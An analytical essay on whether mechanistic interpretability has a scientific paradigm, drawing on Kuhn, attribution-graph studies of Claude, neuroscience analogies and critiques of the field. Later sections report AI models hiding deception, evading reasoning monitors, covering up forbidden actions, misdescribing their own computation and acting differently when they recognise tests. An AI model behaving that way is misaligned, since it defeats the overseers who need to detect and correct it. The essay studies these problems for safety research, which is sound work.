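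The newcomers often came from outside NLP, or outside machine learning altogether. Many worried that language models could threaten humanity's existence and hoped that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know these newcomers existed. Some of the newcomers argued against publishing at all in case it helped people build dangerous systems.

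As a result, researchers repeated some work. NLP researchers had already learned that probes can mislead. In some badly designed experiments, probes even seemed to find more information in random vectors than in trained ones. The NLP researchers had responded with better baselines and causal checks, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic research on probes and sparse autoencoders later faced many of the same criticisms. Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, though other groups had used it in 2020. The guide also classified patching as mechanistic, but not the 2022 paper. By 2023, NLP researchers were publicly complaining that mechanistic researchers kept reinventing NLP tools.

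This history matters because Kuhn held that a paradigm governs a group of people before it governs a subject, so anyone who asks whether a field has a paradigm must first work out who belongs to the field. Two communities that did not read each other's papers could hardly build on each other's results, which counts against their already sharing a paradigm, but they could still acquire one. Kuhn noted that there was no physics community until the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and experimental natural philosophy merged.

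In a November 2026 survey, Barez, Saphra and many colleagues describe formerly scattered communities as increasingly converging under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They also say that the field's scope and standards are still evolving.

### Whether researchers agree on progress

Much of the dispute is over the word "paradigm". Sharkey and his critics agree that most of the field's ideas are old, that nobody has defined a feature properly and that the current framework is unsatisfactory, but only Sharkey calls such a framework a paradigm. Kuhn wrote in his postscript that even the competing schools of a pre-paradigmatic period have paradigms, so interpretability could have one, as Sharkey argues, and still not be ready for normal science.

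The answer also depends on whether researchers in fact agree on which results count as progress. Kuhn wrote that professional judgement in a mature community is "relatively unanimous".

The work on the Jacobian lens came close to this, at least where the answer was known in advance. Elsewhere the standard for success has shifted. In the first wave it was enough to find structure that people could interpret, and much second-wave work still aimed at that. Smith and colleagues instead asked whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods at a practical task, a test that a latent with a clear meaning may fail.

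Researchers also seem to differ over how much their methods can prove. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used AI models to rate whether up to 186 claims from the literature were stronger than their methods could support. A typical overstatement is to infer from a probe alone that the network uses the information the probe detects. The share of claims rated too strong was between 34% and 51%, depending on the model. Agreement between the raters was between 0.52 and 0.64 for different types of paper, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the raters were not people, this is only indirect evidence about the field, but it suggests that supported claims are hard to tell from exaggerated ones even with written criteria.

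Findings about circuits can conflict even before anyone interprets them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices researchers make when looking for a circuit, using only defensible options, and reports that the findings flipped at a rate of 73%. The choice of metric mattered most, but holding it constant lowered the rate by only 14 percentage points. Two groups could therefore use the same library on the same model and publish different circuits without either making a mistake.

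In 2026, several groups tried to supply the missing standards and proposed different ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) assesses four families of methods by whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and useful for prediction. It concludes that none clearly meets all three criteria and that sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that every group report its circuits in the same form, with scores for preservation, localization and minimality, so that software can check them. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions, including completeness and whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

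These lists overlap, but judging a circuit by different lists would not always give the same result. A circuit that predicts only part of a behaviour well could meet the criteria of falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction, yet score badly on completeness. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that the threshold for success may be arbitrary. The chemists who argued about atoms agreed on combining weights, but interpretability researchers do not yet have a measurement for circuits that all sides accept.

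## Biology and neuroscience as models for studying neural networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that interpretability, a field without agreed standards, borrow them from natural science. They were working on a single image classifier at OpenAI, and suggested studying a trained network much as biologists study an organism, whose parts nobody designed and researchers have to discover.

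### The microscope and the cell

*Zoom In* begins with the microscope, which let biologists see cells and so gave them a new kind of thing to study. In 2020 most interpretability research looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues instead spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights between them, and were surprised by how understandable these were. They stated their conclusions as three speculative claims about features, circuits and how widely both recur, modelled on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought strong claims were worth stating even if they might turn out to be wrong.

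Olah and colleagues also wrote that their field was "eerily reminiscent" of Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic sciences. Researchers disagreed about what to study, how to study it and how to judge the results. Deep learning researchers often wanted a benchmark, and human-computer interaction researchers wanted user studies, both of which measure whether a method is useful. Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether its claims are true, so they proposed falsifiability as the standard. It is hard even to state a precise claim about a whole network, but anyone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. But each claim about a circuit covers very little of what the network does, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that such claims would eventually add up to claims about the whole model.

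Some interpretability researchers worried that this sort of work was too qualitative to be regarded as science. Olah and colleagues replied that the microscope languished for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. This is a good defence of careful description, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that cells have visible boundaries, so two people looking through a microscope can agree on where one ends. In a later paper, some of the same researchers concede that cells are well defined, whereas their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

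### Building an attribution graph

That later paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper's main tool is the attribution graph, the kind of diagram that Anthropic's free software draws. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced these graphs in a companion paper, using an 18-layer model.

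The researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, because MLP neurons are usually polysemantic. The transcoder has many more units, called features. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, and most are inactive on any given input. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, and a feature in one layer can write directly to any later layer.

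The replacement imitates the original imperfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes to make up the difference. If an MLP writes 5.0 to some entry of the residual stream and the transcoder writes 4.6, an error node supplies the missing 0.4. Nobody can interpret an error node, but its size measures how much the features have left out. The researchers keep the original attention heads and fix each head's attention pattern to the one recorded on that prompt.

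With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the error nodes and the words of the prompt. The graph has a node for each active feature and an edge for each contribution:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight linking it to the later one

For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a value of 2 (the numbers are invented). The complete graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove nodes and edges that contribute little to the output. They then label each remaining feature by reading passages that activate it, and group features with related meanings by hand.

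The finished graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by suppressing or adding groups of features in Claude itself, and they choose the labels and groups before measuring the results.

### Dallas and the rabbit

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a similar sentence it had memorised, or by working out the state first and then the capital. The graph showed both. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin", while a weaker path led directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

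When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Claude gave words that were not capitals. In the best test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from the same prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Suppressing features can disrupt an output for many reasons, but few wrong accounts of the mechanism would have predicted that answer.

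The second case is a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. They had expected Claude, which writes one word at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

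When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Adding a "green" feature made it end a line with "green" and change the rest of the line to fit. The same interventions had no effect at other positions. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, which seems fair, since a representation of a later word shapes the earlier ones. But they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

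These examples are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. A known limitation of the method is that it holds attention fixed. When they asked Claude for the opposite of "small", a crucial step worked by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the graph could not show this. Some successful interventions are also weak evidence, because the technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects within those layers match the graph automatically. Changes in Claude's output are a better test.

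Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They call interpretability pre-paradigmatic, as *Zoom In* did five years earlier, and expect descriptive work to help the field find the right concepts, as it did in biology.

### A chip that people already understood

Description leads to understanding only if the methods can find what matters. Neuroscientists cannot easily check whether theirs can, since nobody knows how the brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a fully understood chip used in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation of all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games,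 Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

They began with lesions, the equivalent of ablation. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw a game's first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Each transistor in the last group does a small part of some general job, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needed before its first frame and the others did not. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the lesions that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

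Other methods also found patterns that meant little. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of those shown had a direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted transistors into types, although the chip has only one physical type. Average activity in each region had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. Some results were correct. One method identified the chip's clock signal. Another detected that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers.

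None of the methods found the organisation that any student of computer engineering learns. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, and stores the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording had all the data they could want, about 1.5 gigabytes for every second of simulated activity, and concluded that unlimited data is "in no way sufficient" for understanding.

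Interpretability researchers can reply that they have much better access than neuroscientists do, and that they also control the task. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a typical brain scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can read every activation in a language model exactly. Access alone is not enough, because Jonas and Kording had the same access to every transistor. Control of the task is a better reply. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have meant far more if they could have chosen exactly which code the chip was running. Lindsey and colleagues could do something close to this by comparing two prompts that were identical except that one had "Dallas" where the other had "Oakland".

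Even so, good access has not yet produced a general theory of how language models work. Adam Shai similarly doubted the framework that interpretability took from neuroscience. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods explain only a narrow range of abilities, prompts or neurons. In one project they describe, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation for each neuron in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 explanations matched their neurons' behaviour well, but the vast majority did not.

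The chip is also an imperfect stand-in for a trained network. Engineers designed the chip to a plan, whereas a trained network might have no tidy hierarchy for a method to miss. Jonas and Kording were also cautious about generalising from the chip to brains. But if methods cannot recover a structure that researchers know is there, researchers have little reason to trust those methods on systems whose structure is unknown.

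### Marr's three levels

Jonas and Kording knew what their methods had missed because they could describe the chip at several levels. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementational level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

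Keller and Eisenmann note that people already seem to know a language model's hardware, its software (a series of matrix multiplications), and its training objective (predicting the next token). Yet nobody could have predicted from these that Claude would choose "rabbit" at the line break. Knowing how transformers run is like knowing how a chip executes programs without knowing which program it is running.

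Addition shows why researchers need more than one level of analysis. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, so at the computational level it does what a schoolchild does. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses a different algorithm. One set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. A researcher who looked only at Claude's answers, or believed its explanation, would have got the algorithm wrong.

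Working only from the bottom up has the opposite problem. A researcher could list everything each transistor on the chip does without realising that some of them form an adder. Jonas and Kording thought the most obvious help would have come from better theories, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Researchers can use lower-level descriptions to correct mistaken ideas about what the system is for, and vice versa. Keller and Eisenmann place the study of single neurons at the implementational level and circuit analysis at the algorithmic level, so the question of what a model is computing, and why, has the fewest tools of its own.

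### A theory from neuroscience

Anthropic's researchers have since tried to use a theory of the brain, global workspace theory, as a guide. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and it is about the difference between what the brain processes and what a person has access to. As Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains, people do not notice the brain activity that adjusts their posture, but they can describe a plan about where to go shopping. According to the theory, many specialised processes work separately, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace that they can all read.

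*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for a similar workspace in Claude. The researchers took five properties from the theory: information in the workspace should be available for report, respond to instructions, support reasoning, serve many different tasks, and make up only a small part of all the processing. They built the J-lens to find representations with the first property, meaning that Claude could put them into words, and then tested whether these representations had the other four.

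They define the "J-space" as the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations at any layer. In one experiment, they split Claude's representation of a concept into a part inside the J-space, with 6 or 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then repeated the swap of "Soccer" for "Rugby" with each part, across a range of categories. With changes of equal size, swapping the inside part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the outside part's success rate fell to zero.

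Another experiment showed a difference between reasoning and routine tasks. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said that the passage was in French and named the franc, instead of the peseta, as the country's old currency. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed most of the J-space, Claude stayed fluent but did much worse at tasks that required several steps of reasoning.

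The theory therefore influenced more than the paper's terminology, but the paper does not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture. A transformer has no obviously separate processors competing for the workspace, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating. The paper also takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

Anthropic invited comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark but list several differences between Claude and people. In people, information seems to enter the workspace all at once or not at all. The paper's first draft had not shown this in Claude, but in later analyses Claude showed a similar switch when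 it read something ambiguous. The J-space also seemed too large, because it held about 25 tokens and people can hold only three or four things in working memory, but the tokens turned out to express only about six ideas.

They also suggested tests from their own field. In one, a person has to avoid an obvious response, which takes deliberate control that giving the response doesn't. The Anthropic team adapted it by showing Claude a passage that implied France without naming it. They asked Claude to name either the country or a different one, and removed "France" from the early layers of the J-space. Claude could still name France as well as before, but when asked for a different country, it mistakenly named France about five times as often. If the removal had simply damaged Claude's knowledge of France, it should have affected Claude's ability to name the country too.

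The theory helped in the way Jonas and Kording had in mind, by suggesting an experiment that could have failed. The results are weaker evidence that the theory is right about brains or is the best theory for Claude. Dehaene and colleagues agree that the results are compatible with rival theories of consciousness, although they think those theories offer less guidance about what to look for. The J-lens also finds only single-token concepts, so if the workspace holds much else, it could look smaller and more verbal than it is.

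### Exceptions in biology and physics

Whether researchers should be satisfied with such results depends on which science they take as their model. Biologists can keep the generalisation that mammals give birth to live young even though the platypus lays eggs. Physicists studying the moon's perigee, however, had to account for all of its motion or admit that something was wrong.

The finding that Claude chose a rhyme in advance in about half of the poems is a good result by the standards of biology. It describes something Claude does, as a field study describes a species' behavior, and it doesn't need a law that covers every poem. By the standards of physics, the other half is an anomaly. The three-quarters of prompts for which the attribution graphs gave no satisfying insight are also anomalies, unless someone can say in advance which prompts will fail and why.

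Biology's tolerance of exceptions is a drawback for researchers who want a paradigm. Kuhn thought that scientists learn from anomalies where their paradigm is wrong, but researchers who treat every failure as one more exception will rarely notice an anomaly. Biologists do not treat every failure this way. They gave up Schwann's third claim altogether once they learned that new cells come from existing ones.

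Biologists can also rely on what they learn about cells in one species often holding in others, because species share ancestors. Interpretability researchers cannot yet take for granted that findings will carry over between networks. Olah and colleagues saw in 2020 that their programme depended on this kind of similarity. If networks were alike, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features, but otherwise they would have to study a few important models and hope that companies stopped changing them every year. At the time, the evidence for shared features was anecdotal and came from image classifiers.

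Which science researchers take as their model matters most for safety. A biologist who sees one crow use a tool has shown that crows can use tools, but no number of such observations shows what crows never do. Lindsey and colleagues accept the same limit for their method. They write that finding no dangerous reasoning in a model would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed it.

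## The objection that interpretability is popular because it is easy to study

Some people in AI safety think researchers choose interpretability because it gives them tidy results, whether or not those results bear on the worst dangers. They compare these researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Critics use this comparison to make three independent complaints: that alignment researchers as a group avoid the hardest problems, that interpretability researchers study toy models and hand-picked behaviours, and that newcomers join the field for its prestige.

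Even if all three were true, interpretability could still be a normal science. For Kuhn, a puzzle must have an assured solution but doesn't have to be important, so a field can have many good puzzles that do little for safety.

### Which problems alignment researchers choose

John Wentworth makes the general complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He had hoped that alignment would stop being pre-paradigmatic and then progress much faster. By the end of 2024 he had given up that hope, because the field had mostly organised itself around easy problems.

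Wentworth illustrates his explanation with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly decides that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and produces some small experiments. He feels he is making progress and his funders can see results, so he stays. If this happens across a whole field, most of the people left will be working on whatever is easy, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Wentworth grants that the easy problems could still be the right ones, but the selection would happen whether or not they were.

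He thinks something similar happens in one person's thinking. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders briefly how to manage without reliable sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to an easier problem. She finds a justification only afterwards, for example that solving the easier version will help a little.

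Wentworth assumes in the post that most alignment research is like this, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. Leo Gao, another researcher, compared the complaint to the old criticism that making neural networks bigger was no progress towards real intelligence because they only matched surface patterns. Yet bigger networks went much further than the methods that tried to tackle intelligence directly.

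Wentworth mainly criticizes work other than interpretability. When Gao brought interpretability up, Wentworth agreed that it was much closer to the kind of field he wanted. He thought most interpretability work was bad, but that the field might plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if people had about ten times as long as they seemed to have.

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) criticises interpretability, especially the plan to catch a deceptive model by looking inside it. One way would be to list all the model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie objects that features are not dangerous on their own. A feature for guns might only mean that the model can recognise a gun.

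A model might also be deceptive without having any deceptive thoughts to find. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who compares such a model to a factory cleaning robot that has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but it could still seize power when the chance came.

Segerie thought it would be much easier to monitor the reasoning that models write out in English before they answer. Hubinger disagreed in the comments on Segerie's post. He considered the alternatives to interpretability even harder and pointed out that a model need not write down its deception legibly. Newer models have strengthened his case. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without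 putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, goes further in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and argues that some evidence can only come from inside a model. He writes that trying to detect deception by talking to a model is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. When he wrote, researchers had made models lie in somewhat artificial experiments, but nobody had found deceitful or power-hungry thoughts in a model in a natural setting. He thought this might be why people disagreed so strongly about the risk, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun".

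Amodei also wants interpretability to be an independent check on training, like an exam whose questions the students have not seen. That works only if developers do not train models to pass the check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, had already objected that penalising the bad thoughts a tool detects also trains the model to have thoughts the tool cannot detect.

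*Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". This further limits Amodei's argument. His case for looking inside models still holds, because one clear example of a model plotting would matter a great deal. But the "brain scan" he hopes for, which would reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027, is much harder to achieve.

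### Toy models and hand-picked behaviours

Someone could agree that safety research has to look inside models and still object to what interpretability researchers have chosen to study. Segerie thought they had studied induction heads because induction heads were easy to study. He also noticed that even the easy cases were hard. One group refined its account of a two-layer model four times, and the result still recovered only 86% of the loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

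Segerie had started by rereading *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of posts in which Stephen Casper judges the field by its usefulness to engineers. Casper found that researchers relied on cherry-picked examples, toy problems and much human labour. Engineers rarely used the researchers' tools, and nobody was publicly known to have used one in a leading commercial model such as ChatGPT.

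Casper's main worry about toy problems was that a person could write a simple program to solve them. People use neural networks for problems they cannot solve that way, so explaining how a network solves a toy problem is weak evidence that anyone could explain how one solves the others. One well-known circuit in GPT-2 supplies the final name in sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to Mary. According to the published account, it finds the names, discards any that appear twice, and outputs the one that is left. Casper tried a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. Bob and Charlie both appear twice, so these steps would give "Alice", but GPT-2 correctly gave "Charlie". The researchers had explained how the model handles the sentences they chose, but not how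 it identifies indirect objects in general.

Casper also complained that people judged interpretability more generously than other methods. Segerie's example is a 2023 paper that found effective attacks on leading chatbots without looking inside them. He suspected that the AI safety community would have been far more excited if researchers had found the same attacks by studying a model's internals.

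Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that the hard cases have simple explanations. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they think it unlikely that anyone could summarise its behaviour in a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If someone could, the developers might never have needed such a large model. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

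They would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. They do not want all mechanistic work to stop, but they think its record justifies much less money and attention than it gets.

The argument about terabytes counts more against a complete explanation of a model than against a short explanation of a single mistake. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky describes a demonstration with a model that thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers looked at which activations were strongest, especially on the word "bigger", and read English summaries of what each had previously responded to. Some of the strongest were related to the September 11 attacks, dates in general, or Bible verses. If 9.9 and 9.11 are dates or verses, 9.11 comes later. When the researchers suppressed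 the activations for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. This is one more hand-picked case, but the explanation is one sentence long, and the researchers could test it without understanding the rest of the model.

Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected to asking for practical uses in advance. In his reply to Segerie's post, he asked readers to imagine Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its uses. Ngo thought that people in alignment spent too much time reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted, and too little looking for research that would give them useful feedback. Segerie answered that anyone could defend any line of research in the same way. He has a point, because although sciences usually begin with cases that researchers can handle, so do research programmes that go nowhere.

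Interpretability researchers have at least moved to bigger models. Amodei describes how Anthropic went from finding simple mechanisms, such as copying, to finding more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. This answers the complaint about toy models well, but the complaint about hand-picked behaviours less well. Amodei believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, 30 million is at most about 3% of them, and the features that are easiest to find may not be the ones that matter for safety.

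Segerie later became more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, though he stood by his view of the community's priorities. Google DeepMind's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders weaken the first reason for his optimism.

### Careers, prestige and the field's share of effort

Segerie also thought that too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. At ARENA, the course with the interpretability exercises, 14 of the students' 16 final research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Apart Research's weekend hackathons on interpretability drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Interpretability was also among the hardest subjects to get into at MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, and Segerie worried that rejected applicants were losing motivation.

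He included himself in the criticism. He had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wanted a way to use it, and took up interpretability without asking many questions. He then steered too many other people towards it. A notice for a discussion of Segerie's post lists some of the field's attractions: the work is tractable, easy to teach and easy to start, and regular scientific venues will publish it.

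Prestige may also have helped make interpretability popular. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) says it is probably the most broadly respected direction in alignment. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it attracts "neats", researchers with a taste for mathematical order, and that too much of its support comes from the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. But academics have not always shared this enthusiasm. Amodei mentions reports that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a very popular interpretability workshop for reasons that seemed like pretexts.

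The person who ran that round of ARENA disputed Segerie's reading of the 14 projects. The projects were meant to give students practice in engineering and teamwork, and did not have to be about safety. Many students chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work in it. This makes the choice look more innocent, but it also supports part of the complaint, since the students chose what was close at hand. Ngo agreed that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. He blamed the lack of a convincing case for the alternatives and said the best way to correct the balance would be to make one.

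These figures are good evidence that interpretability was crowded with newcomers in 2023, but they show little else. A hackathon takes a weekend, so attendance reflects people's curiosity more than the work they go on to do. ARENA teaches interpretability, so its students are not typical. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were also too concentrated in the field. None of his figures measures interpretability's share of alignment papers, jobs or grants.

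The funding figures also don't show what share of alignment money goes to interpretability. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *The Story So Far* that tens of millions of dollars have gone into the field. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who call themselves fans of interpretability, compare it with work on making AI more capable, not with the rest of alignment. They guess that in early 2025 it had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding, which would mean a tenth as much money per person.

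Both sides could be right, because interpretability may take up too much of a small alignment community's effort and still be tiny compared with the industry whose products it studies. The argument for moving people from interpretability to governance depends on the first comparison, while Amodei's argument that AI companies should put more resources into interpretability depends on the second.

### Whether methods carry over to hard cases

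Galileo's point pendulum was also an easy case, but it was a good place to start because Huygens and Bernoulli could build on it to solve harder problems. An easy case in interpretability is likewise a useful starting point if the methods that work on it also work on harder cases. If they do not, the objection holds, because the case's main appeal is that it is easy to study.

Cases can be hard for different reasons, and size may not be the main one. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out a particular task, so the method carried over to a much larger model, but this took months of intensive work. The components also did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format, so other parts of the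 model must also have been involved.

Researchers found a similar problem in BERT, a smaller language model from Google. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron and saw a convincing pattern. When they repeated the search in a different dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated the neuron no longer fit that pattern. In both studies, the explanation failed when the inputs changed, even though the model stayed the same.

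testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on more difficult inputs. The post responds to the company Goodfire, which had reported that it could explain neurons well enough to predict their behaviour. The author wants to know which texts Goodfire used, and suggests several that would be harder:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
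- gibberish
- odd words or sequences known to make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other texts that developers give special weight in training
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards

A simple way to test an explanation is to check whether researchers can predict the model's behaviour better with it than by reading the prompt alone. Safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour, so an explanation that works only on ordinary text is of little use to them.

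Another commenter on Segerie's post suggested dealing with cherry-picking by explaining randomly selected parts of a model. The commenter thought reasonable performance on random parts would be a big step forward, even if it took an enormous amount of labour. At the time, when researchers replaced part of a model with their explanation of it, the result usually performed worse than a far smaller model, even on the cases they had picked. A sceptic in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* made much the same complaint, but accepted that methods can start out far from useful and slowly become powerful enough to matter.

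Using a method is harder still when nobody knows the answer, as the disappointing trial of the Jacobian lens on hidden behaviour suggests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now investigates real incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Nobody chose these incidents because they were easy, so they are a fairer test than a rhyming couplet. They are still easier than the case Segerie had in mind, because the investigators already know that something went wrong.

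## The view that interpretability should be judged by the safety problems it solves

By the end of 2025, some of the best-known people in interpretability had accepted part of the streetlight criticism. That December, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, which had been the field's main ambition, and now chose its problems for their importance to safety. The group included two people who had equipped the field, Nanda by creating TransformerLens and Callum McDougall by writing the ARENA tutorials.

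The team wants a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. On this view, a mature science of neural networks is worth building only if it serves that aim. Nanda and colleagues say their new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and they don't much care whether the team keeps the name.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

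Slow progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. Ablation often misleads because other parts of a model compensate for the missing one. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Newer models also work over many steps, use outside tools and pick their words partly at random, so there is far more to explain than the choice of one next word. Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some legible structure, which explains the broad pattern of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They think the field's successes have come from the legible part, and they are willing to leave the rest unexplained.

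To avoid fooling themselves, some researchers who hold this view tie each project to a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and to a proxy task that measures progress towards that goal on today's models. A good proxy task is one where success would convince them that they were closer to the goal. They also choose problems by comparative advantage. They leave faults that better training data would fix to other people, and focus on problems that involve changing a model's activations or finding out why it did something odd, because interpretability researchers are unusually good at both.

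Their main example is Anthropic's usual alignment tests, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. The North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the proxy task is to suppress a current model's ability to recognise tests. More realistic tests are hard to make, partly because models can detect text that a language model wrote.

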